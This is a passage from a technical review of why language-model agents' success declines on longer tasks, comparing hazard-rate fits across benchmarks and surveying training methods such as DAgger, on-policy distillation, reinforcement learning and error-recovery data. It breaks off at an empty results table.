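Several routes to the goal raise the success rate but don't by themselves produce a falling hazard. Suppose each route has a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, and the agent needs only one of two independent routes to work. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks, giving a k of 1.44. The second route helps most on short tasks, where the two are unlikely to both fail. Multiple routes can explain a low k only if longer tasks offer more of them. If a one-hour task has one route and a four-hour task has four, success falls only from 50% to 23%, and k is 0.55.

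Tests, error messages and an undo function all make mistakes less likely to be fatal. They lower the hazard, and they also change its shape if they help more at some points in the task than at others. For example, a test suite that the agent finishes halfway through makes the second half safer. A task that ends with sending an email or deploying a program has its least reversible action last, so its hazard may rise at the end.

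Finally, an hour of human work may contain only a few steps at which an agent is likely to fail. The number of these steps may grow more slowly than the time a task takes a human, which would lower k even if the hazard per step were constant.

### One set of results, two verdicts

The unit used to measure task length can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time into four classes, each with 33 tasks per field. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs.

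In the simpler harness, the models' average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer ones. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the geometric decay of the p^N model. They count a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long. Qwen3 30B, for example, passed 75.8% of short tasks, so p^N gives 33% for long tasks, but it passed only 22%.

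The task classes span much wider ranges than these multiples suggest. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes, medium ones 5 to 30 minutes, long ones 30 to 120, and very long ones at least 120. An agent with a constant hazard per minute of human working time that succeeded on 76% of 5-minute tasks would succeed on only 20% of 30-minute tasks.

The table shows both comparisons for all ten models. Each prediction starts from a model's own success on short tasks and is then averaged over the models. The doubling column extends the count to eight for the longest class. The last column gives the highest success rates that a constant hazard per minute would allow, because it assumes that every short task took the full 5 minutes and every longer task took the minimum for its class.

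| Class | Observed success | Prediction if length doubles with each class | Highest prediction in human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 5 minutes) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Medium (5–30) | 60% | 62% | 76% |
| Long (30–120) | 51% | 46% | 36% |
| Very long (120 or more) | 52% | 29% | 9% |

The highest prediction for long tasks is 36%, not 20%, because the strongest models raise the average. Still, all ten models did better on long and very long tasks than they could have with a constant hazard per human minute. Like METR's results, these therefore suggest that the hazard falls when measured in human time.

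Even with doubling, the finding of faster decay holds only for medium tasks, where six of the ten models fell below the prediction, one of them by just 0.2 percentage points. On long tasks, only two models fell below it.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster fall to clustered errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the average error rate stays the same, clustering makes success fall more slowly. If errors occur independently on 1% of steps, 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 90% of runs would contain no errors.

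Neither comparison shows how the hazard changes within a run. Six of the ten models did better on very long tasks than on long ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 37% to 55%. A true survival curve can't rise, so the two classes of task must differ in more than length.

### Why the kind of work matters

One such difference is how much an agent has to do per hour of human time. In a pilot study, Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes might need 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people equally long. If each call had a 2% chance of ruining the task, an agent would complete 89% of document tasks that need 6 calls but only 67% of software tasks that need 20.

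The main results show a similar contrast. Khanal and colleagues divided each task into three to six weighted subtasks and gave partial credit for each one completed.

| Average partial credit | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

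In document processing, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts the score. Partial-credit scores can't be converted into a hazard rate, but a single k for the whole suite would describe neither document work nor software well.

HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, rather than by the time a human would need. Buying headphones under a price limit, for example, takes at least eight actions, so it counts as an eight-action task even if an agent makes mistakes and takes fifty.

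One study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks lengthened by inserting necessary steps or combining separate tasks. Success usually held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions in web tasks, and later in operating-system and database tasks.

The steepest fall was in a simulation with two robot arms and three coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini's success went from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew, and Claude 4 Sonnet's went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. For a constant hazard to explain GPT-5-mini's first drop, the second group of tasks would have to be nearly 12 times as long as the first. These figures are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points across three runs. But a steep fall makes sense because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and couldn't change it if a cube ended up in the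 wrong place.

The study's design makes the comparison between fields less informative. The researchers favoured combining separate tasks for web and robot work but inserted steps into operating-system tasks, so some of the difference could come from how the tasks were lengthened. They also started from web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a baseline run. A task that the model passes 80% of the time could easily be included, yet the model would pass two such tasks combined only 64% of the time. Some of the early drop may therefore come from lucky passes in the baseline.

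### Short for people, hard for agents

In *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the time people need for a short task is a weak guide to whether an agent can do it. The benchmark has 108 computer-use tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. An agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where a moving pop-up used to be, while a person can close it without thinking.

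Success does eventually fall with length.

| Human time in minutes | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45–90 | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90–137 | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137–163 | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163–360 | 17 | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the cumulative hazard is 1.43 on tasks under 45 minutes and 1.79 on tasks of 90 to 137 minutes. The longer tasks take at least twice as long, but their cumulative hazard is only a quarter higher, which suggests that most of the difficulty of tasks up to 137 minutes has little to do with length. Success drops steeply on tasks longer than that, though the groups are small. Even with a true success rate of 5% on the 17 longest tasks, GPT-5.5 would fail all of them about 42% of the time.

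A Weibull curve can't fit both the flat start and the late drop. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over "only partially" to general computer use. Agents took more steps on tasks that take humans longer, so longer tasks did involve more work, even where they were only slightly harder to complete.

The scoring resembles Ord's chain of subtasks because a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 55% partial credit and completed 21% of the tasks. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a 55% chance, it would have completed almost none. The passed checkpoints must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks, either because some tasks are much easier or because many checkpoints depend on one fact, such as the right account code.

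### An exponential curve without a long chain

A good fit to Ord's model doesn't show that a task is a chain. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems that combine mathematics with programming. They measured human time by the five fastest solvers of each problem. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as this time increased, and GPT-5.4 had a half-life of about four hours. The fits use only six groups of problems per model and omit groups with no successes, so they are a weak test of the curve's exact shape.

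Solving these problems usually depends on finding one mathematical simplification, after which little work is left that could go wrong. Holmes and Schmitt therefore regard the good fit as encouraging but not decisive evidence for a constant risk of error along a chain of reasoning. A model may simply be less likely to solve problems whose key idea takes people longer to find, even if the solution is short.

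The same data give a curve with a different shape when length is measured in tokens. For GPT-5.4, tokens generated per correct answer grew as human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people twice as long took the model 1.56 times as many tokens. A constant hazard per human minute then becomes a Weibull curve in tokens with a k of about 1.55, which means the hazard rises as the model generates more tokens. The conversion is rough because the token count includes failed attempts and covers only problems the model solved at least half the time.

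The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations analysed. This could mean that models cope relatively well with harder problems, but Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that models waste tokens checking easy answers. Token counts would then be a poor measure of how much work easy problems require.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest that the time a task takes a human can be a poor measure of how many decisive steps it has. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined an extreme case, questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If every minute of video added the same risk of failure, the second figure could be no higher than 5%, apart from lucky guesses.

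METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't require more basic steps. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a link between length and difficulty, it also measured only the parts needed for the answer, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still showed no clear relation to length. Video length is a worse measure than human time, since a person can skip through a video, but the document tasks show that human time can mislead in the same way. A direct test would vary the number of decisive steps while keeping human time fixed.

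Some evidence also counts against a fixed starting difficulty. Khanal and colleagues report that the share of runs ending before the agent had completed even the first subtask rose from 1% in the shortest class of tasks to 25% in the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They read this as another sign of clustered errors, but it could equally mean that longer tasks are harder from the beginning, which would violate the prefix assumption and raise k. The first subtasks differed between classes, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

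The evidence on feedback is mixed. The robot planner that received no feedback failed quickly as its tasks grew. But in Khanal and colleagues' study, performance declined most steeply on software tasks, where agents can run tests. More tool calls per hour, or harder code, may have outweighed the benefit of the tests. None of these studies ran the same tasks with and without feedback at several lengths, so they can't separate these effects.

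Repetition, extra routes and reversible actions remain conjectures as explanations for a low k. The running-total experiment gives a reason to doubt that repetition helps, since its steps were all alike and the models still made more errors as they went on. A benchmark could test this in agents by comparing fifty similar file conversions with fifty varied ones that take people equally long. It could test reversibility by moving the same irreversible action from the end of a task to the middle and checking whether failures move with it.

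## Does learning from its own runs stop an agent's errors from compounding?

Behaviour cloning trains an agent on situations that an expert reached, so the data contain little about what to do after the agent's own mistakes. The obvious remedy is to train it on *on-policy* data, which come from situations the agent reached by its own actions.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, for this purpose in 2011. It works in rounds:

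1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

At the end, one keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In the racing game where the cloned policy kept falling off the track, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's data included examples of this because the learner kept getting stuck.

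The guarantee applies to the states the learner itself reaches. Let e be the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected, and let u again be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert then takes over. After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost no higher than the expert's plus uTe and a constant. With T = 100 steps, e = 1% and u = 3, the main term is 3, compared with 100 in the quadratic bound for cloning.

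The proof relies on a training method whose average loss over the rounds is close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each round's loss is measured on states produced by that round's policy, so if the average loss is low, at least one policy must do well on the states it produces.

The guarantee is useful only if mistakes are recoverable, so that u stays small. It also requires a learner that can represent good behaviour in every kind of state collected. The rate e may well be higher than in cloning, because it covers the states that early policies reach through their mistakes as well as those in the expert's runs.

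Finally, step 3 needs an expert to answer its questions. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for people, who must give quick corrections while the learner stays in control. For an LLM agent, though, the expert is usually a stronger model, which can label any state at any time.

### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In its ordinary form the student learns from the teacher's finished transcripts. This is supervised fine-tuning, and for an agent it amounts to behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. A token's score is

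ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. Unlike DAgger, this method needs the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the scoring with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

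This limits how well the method can stop errors from compounding. The student learns to avoid the first mistake, but it learns to correct a mistake only if the teacher would have corrected it given the same flawed text. A teacher that builds on its own errors will train the student to do the same.

On-policy distillation takes little compute, though. Qwen3's developers reported a score of 55.0% on the AIME'24 mathematics competition after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, whereas on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also adopted on-policy distillation.

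The table compares the main methods, including reinforcement learning.

| Method | Whose runs | What the learner is trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher's | Teacher's action at every step |
| DAgger | Learner's, often mixed with the teacher's | Teacher's action at every step |
| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Teacher's score for every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner's | Usually one score for the whole run |

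### Results on agents with many steps

The competition problems above need only a single answer, but *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, with up to 30 turns per task. A 3-billion-parameter student succeeded on 32% of tasks after fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts and 66% after on-policy distillation. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 54% and 75%. The teacher succeeded on 86%.

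The teacher also assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as a run went on. This could mean that the student was imitating badly, or that it had reached situations where the teacher was no longer a good guide. Weak students ended up doing very badly. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a different teacher, ended with a success rate of 0.3% on ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse by gradually increasing the number of turns the student plays. In one version, the student starts by playing only the opening turns. In the other, the teacher plays most of the task and the student finishes it, taking over earlier as training proceeds. With either version, Qwen3-1.7B reached about 24%, and the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter students rose to as much as 81% and 86%.

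Two studies of software agents mixed the student's and teacher's actions within a run. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let the student start each task, then switched to the teacher at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept only the runs that passed the tests and trained the student on the teacher's part. The table shows their results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects.

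| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 mixed runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 mixed runs | 40.0% |

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, followed the original algorithm more closely. At each turn, either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acted, and the teacher's share of turns shrank during training. The student learned from the teacher's choice at every turn, whoever had acted. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way fixed 29.8% of the bugs, compared with 26.2% for on-policy distillation. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the figures were 27.3% and 23.4%. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than either method at both sizes.

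Training on states that the student reaches helps. Gaps of three or four points on 500 tasks could partly be luck, but these two studies and the ALFWorld experiments all found an improvement. The gains on software are modest, though, and most of the bugs remained unfixed.

It isn't enough for an agent to learn from its own runs. Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own complete runs that had passed the tests, which barely helped a 7-billion-parameter student and severely harmed the 32-billion one. Training on the student's part of the mixed runs as well as the expert's cut the larger student's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to its score before training. The gains came from learning how an expert responded to the student's situation.

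### Why isn't cloning good enough?

These results are puzzling given the horizon-independent theorem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that if the learner can represent the expert's policy and trains with the log loss, querying the expert during training can't in general improve on cloning without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, a cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with task length.

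One explanation is that real learners can't represent their experts. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured how imitation error grew with task length when the learner can't observe everything. Even after adjusting for length and for the error rate on single actions, it found that error grew strongly with length for cloning and less for DAgger. Cloning had shown little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of data.

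But on-policy distillation also helps when student and teacher share the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation that covers this case: the expert itself makes mistakes. Suppose that at each step a good expert's action is replaced by noise with probability η, and the learner should match the good expert. In the worst case, the number of recorded runs that cloning needs grows in proportion to

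(1 − η)^−(T+2),

where T is the number of steps. With 1% noise, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps but about 24,000 for 1,000.

Learning from its own runs can help an agent because a situation may arise only after a long series of correct actions. An expert who is right 99% of the time gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake in about one run in 23,000, so recordings of the expert hardly ever show what to do there. A learner that acts for itself can reach that situation without the expert's random mistakes, then ask the expert what to do and get the right answer 99% of the time. The number of runs needed then grows only as a power of T, the number of steps.

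In their tests, on-policy training did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was clean. In one test, the task was to add 31 numbers, and the teacher's steps were corrupted 20% of the time. The theorem assumes that the noise is known, and extending it to unknown noise requires a deterministic expert. Still, transcripts of people or models at work surely contain mistakes, and longer ones contain more.

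### Reinforcement learning also uses the agent's own states

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. In a common form called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times and a program scores each finished run. Training then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. Every state in training comes from the agent's own behaviour, including the states that follow its mistakes.

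The quadratic theorem applies to a policy when we know only its error rate on the expert's states. That doesn't describe an agent well if developers have trained it on the results of its own runs. No theorem shows that such an agent's total error grows only linearly. But people usually expect quadratic growth because the agent has never practised in the situations its errors create, and that no longer holds in general. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model better at recovering from a wrong digit planted in its working.

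Today's agents still learn partly by imitation. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict existing text, and fine-tuning on transcripts usually follows. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model for command-line work on over 290 billion tokens to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can add more to an agent's score than the fine-tuning that precedes it. In *T1* (2026), fine-tuning raised a terminal agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 5.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then added 14.6. The smaller gain may understate fine-tuning's contribution, because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and might have achieved much less without it.

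### Is the gain larger on long tasks?

If errors compound because an agent has never practised continuing after its own mistakes, training on its own runs should help most on long tasks. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports results by task length for a model that directs an embodied agent, before and after reinforcement learning. The test set has 1,503 tasks, split about evenly between short and long. The cumulative hazards in the table are calculated from the success rates.

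| | Up to 10 subtasks | More than 10 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success after fine-tuning | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| Success after reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 29.4% |
| Cumulative hazard after fine-tuning | 1.42 | 1.98 |
| Cumulative hazard after reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Reduction in hazard | 34% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning raised success 1.6-fold on short tasks and 2.1-fold on long ones, but the larger ratio does not by itself show that it helped more on long tasks. The same proportional cut in the hazard produces a larger ratio on tasks with lower success. If reinforcement learning had cut the hazard on long tasks by 34%, as it did on short ones, success there would have been 27%, close to the actual 29%.

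A Weibull curve fitted to these figures would have a shape parameter k about a fifth lower after reinforcement learning, whatever the average task lengths in the two groups. But with about 750 tasks in each group, that difference is within sampling error, so the data are consistent with reinforcement learning lowering the hazard without changing its shape.

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast in *MEM1*. Their agent searches for information to answer several questions in one task, and after each turn it replaces its history with a short summary. They trained one version on transcripts from GPT-4o and another by reinforcement learning, on tasks with two questions. On single questions, the version trained on transcripts scored 30% and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 41%. The first broke down at around six questions per task, while the second still answered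 some correctly at sixteen.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain that endurance. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher were also trained with reinforcement learning, but on single questions, and they keep their full history. The next table shows the share of questions answered correctly, calculated from the average number of correct answers per task.

| Model | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
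|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepResearcher | 27% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Search-R1 | 23% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no special training | 37% | 19% | 4% |

Search-R1 and DeepResearcher did worse on long tasks than a larger model that had not been trained on its own runs. Training an agent on its own short runs can evidently leave it unprepared for long ones. MEM1's decline was also partly due to its limit of 20 turns on the longer tasks, which left barely one turn per question when there were 16 questions.

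Imitation can also improve performance on long tasks if the examples are long enough. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), tripling the length of the fine-tuning material raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111 and the number of tasks solved at least eight times from 2 to 6. Lengthening it further produced no additional overall gain. If one method in a comparison gets longer examples than the other, researchers could easily mistake the effect of length for a benefit of on-policy data.

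### What on-policy training can't reach

Reinforcement learning teaches an agent little when success is rare. An agent that gets each of 300 necessary steps right with probability 0.99 completes about 5% of its runs. If it attempts each task eight times, two thirds of these groups contain no success, so no run stands out as better than the rest. At 600 steps, 98% of the groups contain no success. This is why Li and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning baseline on only 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, out of more than 2,000. This restriction also makes the baseline a weak test of what reinforcement learning could do.

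A single score at the end of a successful run can't separate its good steps from its bad ones. Lauffer and colleagues found that some agents read the same files over and over and still passed the tests because the bug was easy. Reinforcement learning based on that final score would reward these loops. The smaller student model scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another set of bugs, when its fine-tuning data excluded such runs and 11% when it included them.

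Developers can score parts of a run instead. Training for *IQuest-Q1* gave extra rewards for measurable progress in long runs and ignored failures caused by a faulty environment rather than the agent. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student produces and can do so on unfinished runs, but *TurnOPD* (2026) cites studies that found such detailed supervision unreliable on long runs. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that the student's training didn't provide.

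Long runs also yield few scores for the time they take. Eight attempts at a six-hour task take 48 agent-hours and yield eight scores. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train on shorter tasks, which leaves agents without practice at the later parts of long runs.

*h1* (2025) gives a simple model in which the chance of getting step j right, if all earlier steps were right, is the product of a basic reliability p and a factor σ_j that depends on the step's position in the task. Practice on short tasks can raise p, but the model assumes that it can't improve σ_j for steps beyond the training length. The paper therefore proposes gradually lengthening the training tasks. The assumption is probably too strict, since MEM1 trained on tasks with two questions and kept some ability on tasks with sixteen, but Search-R1 nearly fits it.

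A different harness, a new version of a tool or an impatient user can lead even an agent trained on its own runs into situations that never arose in training. For this reason, IQuest-Q1's developers trained it with several harnesses, including versions of Claude Code and Codex. Training can also miss rare mistakes that matter because they destroy something valuable. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not occur in 10,000 training runs.

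As an agent improves during training, it makes fewer mistakes and so gets less practice at handling them. DAgger protects against forgetting by keeping the labels from earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning mostly uses fresh runs, so the states that follow a mistake may become rare in its data even though they can still occur in use.

### A lower hazard or a different shape?

No published study seems to have shown that training an agent on its own runs changes how its hazard rises or falls during a run, as well as the hazard's overall level. Such a study would have to record when runs go wrong on the same tasks before and after training.

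In the terms of *h1*, a higher p lowers the hazard at every step, while better σ_j at late steps would make the hazard rise less or fall more over the run. Most comparisons report only an overall success rate, which can't separate these two effects. A change in the hazard's level, with no change in how it rises or falls over the run, can explain the results by length in *Replan for Error Recovery*.

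*To Distill or Decide?* comes closer, because the average cost per step grew less with length under DAgger than under cloning, which is evidence of less compounding. But as in the no-repair case, the cost per step can rise while the hazard of a first mistake stays constant. The fine-tuned version of MEM1 may have broken down on long tasks because errors built up, or because it handled a prompt with many questions badly from the first turn.

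Lauffer and colleagues converted each agent's history at every turn of a run into a list of numbers and measured how far the student's histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly, rose sharply between turns 10 and 30, and then kept rising, even though the students had trained on the expert's transcripts. This confirms that cloned agents drift away from their training data as they work. It doesn't show that they fail more often after drifting, since an agent can take an unusual route and still do well. The measurement also covered only cloned students.

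Results from the Qwen3 thinking models in the running-total experiment hint that reinforcement learning can remove a cause of rising error rates. But these models resisted planted errors only with reasoning switched on, so the training alone can't have been enough. Hamilton's fits to METR's data show no clear change in k as reinforcement learning became a standard part of agent training, though the fits could easily have missed a modest change.

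## Can agents be trained to recover from mistakes?

An agent that trains on its own runs practises recovering only when a run happens to go wrong in a way the agent can still fix. Developers can give agents more practice by building training data around mistakes. Their methods differ mainly in where the mistakes come from and which parts of a run the model learns to reproduce.

### Starting from a failed run

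Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to continue from the state in which its own failed attempts had left a computer:

1. The model attempts each command-line task several times. The system saves the state of the machine after each attempt and then runs the tests.
2. After a failure, a stronger model takes over the saved machine and reads the record of the attempt. It knows that the attempt failed, but not which tests it failed.
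3. Filters discard continuations that still fail, break the task's rules or keep repeating a useless command. About 10,000 remain.
4. The small model trains on 6,000 of these continuations, with the failed attempt in its context.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts ordinary tasks and also tries to rescue its own recent failures, 16 times each.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model solved 20.2% of tasks before training and 25.8% after step 4. Standard reinforcement learning raised this to 28.0%, and the version with rescue attempts raised it to 34.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the last two results differ by about six tasks, which could be due to chance. The model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where there is no machine to repair, also rose from 73% to 93%, so some of the improvement may be in general reasoning.

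Recovery improved for all five kinds of error that Xie and colleagues distinguished, but it stayed at or below 32% for every kind except misused tools. One reason may be that the training prompt tells the agent that its previous attempt failed. In normal use the agent has to notice the failure itself, so the training gives it more practice at diagnosing and repairing errors than at noticing them.

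The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a teacher that intervenes during the run. The teacher scores each action of a student that operates graphical interfaces, and takes over after an error. The developers repeat the process as the student improves, so the training data shift towards the mistakes it still makes. *ReTerm* similarly draws on the newest failures first.

### Planting the errors

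A strong teacher model rarely makes a weak student's mistakes, so recordings of its runs contain few examples of recovery for the student to learn from. In *TermiGen*, Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026) made the teacher err on purpose. At each step, the system has a 20% chance of asking the teacher to make a plausible mistake, such as misreading a file or ignoring a requirement. The teacher must diagnose and correct the mistake at its next normal step. A 20-step run therefore contains four planted errors on average. Zhu and colleagues found that this method worked substantially better than training on ordinary expert runs alone.

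*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the same approach to mathematics. Its method, S3C-MATH, inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to find and fix them.

In an older version of this idea from robotics, the system adds small random disturbances while an expert demonstrates a movement, and records how the expert corrects for them. The robot learns to return to the usual path from nearby positions. This gives it the wide coverage that plain cloning needs, according to the results of Simchowitz and colleagues. Robot recordings can also include larger mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3,156 episodes, some of which contain an error followed by a recovery. Random noise is less useful for a language agent, because a random command doesn't resemble the mistakes an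 agent makes.

Planted errors can have the same problem if they differ from the agent's own. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the errors matters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for computer use on different sets of 100,000 examples. Their tests included the OSWorld benchmark and a set of tasks that start after a known error.

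| Training examples | Success on OSWorld | Success after a known error |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without repairs | 15.3% | 10.4% |
| 90% human steps, 10% repairs of human errors | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| 90% human steps, 10% repairs of agents' errors | 18.8% | 19.5% |

Repairs of agents' errors helped far more than repairs of people's errors. Bu and colleagues explain that people's recorded errors are mostly slips that show up at once, whereas agents often make planning errors that become visible only several steps later. The agents' errors came from three other models, not the one being trained, so a model can evidently learn from mistakes it didn't make.

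It is less clear that an agent's own failures are better training material than carefully planted ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *ReTerm*'s 9-billion-parameter model scored 34.8%, and *TermiGen*'s 32-billion-parameter model scored 19.3%. But *TermiGen* started from an older model, and *ReTerm*'s starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, already scored 20.2% before any recovery training.

Too much repair data can also hurt performance. With training examples that all came from agents, Bu and colleagues' model scored highest on OSWorld (21.4%) when repairs made up 10% of the data. With 30% repairs it scored 14.8%, worse than with none. Their trained agents also sometimes spent steps on needless reflection.

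### Keeping the mistake out of the loss

Supervised training on recorded actions teaches a model to reproduce them, including the mistakes. If a fifth of the actions are deliberate errors, a model that imitates the recording perfectly will err on a fifth of its steps.

The usual remedy is to *mask* the wrong step, which keeps it in the context but excludes it from the loss. The model then learns what to do after the mistake without learning to make it. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026), for example, trains an agent to find the part of a long video that answers a question. The training runs include deliberate turns into the wrong segment, but the loss covers only the step back and the move to the correct segment.

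*SWE-Lego* (2026) masks the natural mistakes in expert programming runs and reports a gain of over 2 percentage points. It finds the mistakes by searching the terminal's output for error messages, which takes little compute but misses mistakes that produce no error message. For example, GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder because a command had failed without a message. This filter would have kept the bad step as an example to imitate.

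*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation to each correction. An expert model reads the student model's runs, marks the wrong actions, and writes a critique and a better action for each. The training example contains the student's mistake, a fixed message that the action was wrong, the critique, and the correction. The student learns to write only the critique and the correction. The table gives averages for four student models on customer-service tasks and the simulated shop WebShop.

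| What the student learns to write after a wrong action | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 42.8% |
| Better action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.2% |
| Better action, with the mistake kept | 52.5% |
| Critique, with the mistake kept | 57.4% |
| Critique and better action, with the mistake kept | 59.5% |

Keeping the mistake in the context made little difference on its own, and most of the extra gain came from the critique. The expert also had information that the student lacked, such as the reference solution. When the expert lacked this information too, the success rates of the three smaller students fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

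These students may have learned to avoid mistakes rather than repair them. During the tests, they got no message when an action was wrong, and Zeng and colleagues measured overall success, not recovery. On WebShop, cloning, or training on the expert's own runs, cut the three smaller students' success rates from 24–43% to 15–19% because they kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. On the customer-service tasks, however, cloning did slightly better than training on critiques for two of the three.

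### Rewarding a better second attempt

Reinforcement learning can reward correction directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a mathematics problem, told it there might be an error, and asked for a second answer. They did not tell it whether the first answer was right. The table shows the results with no further training and with three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

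| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
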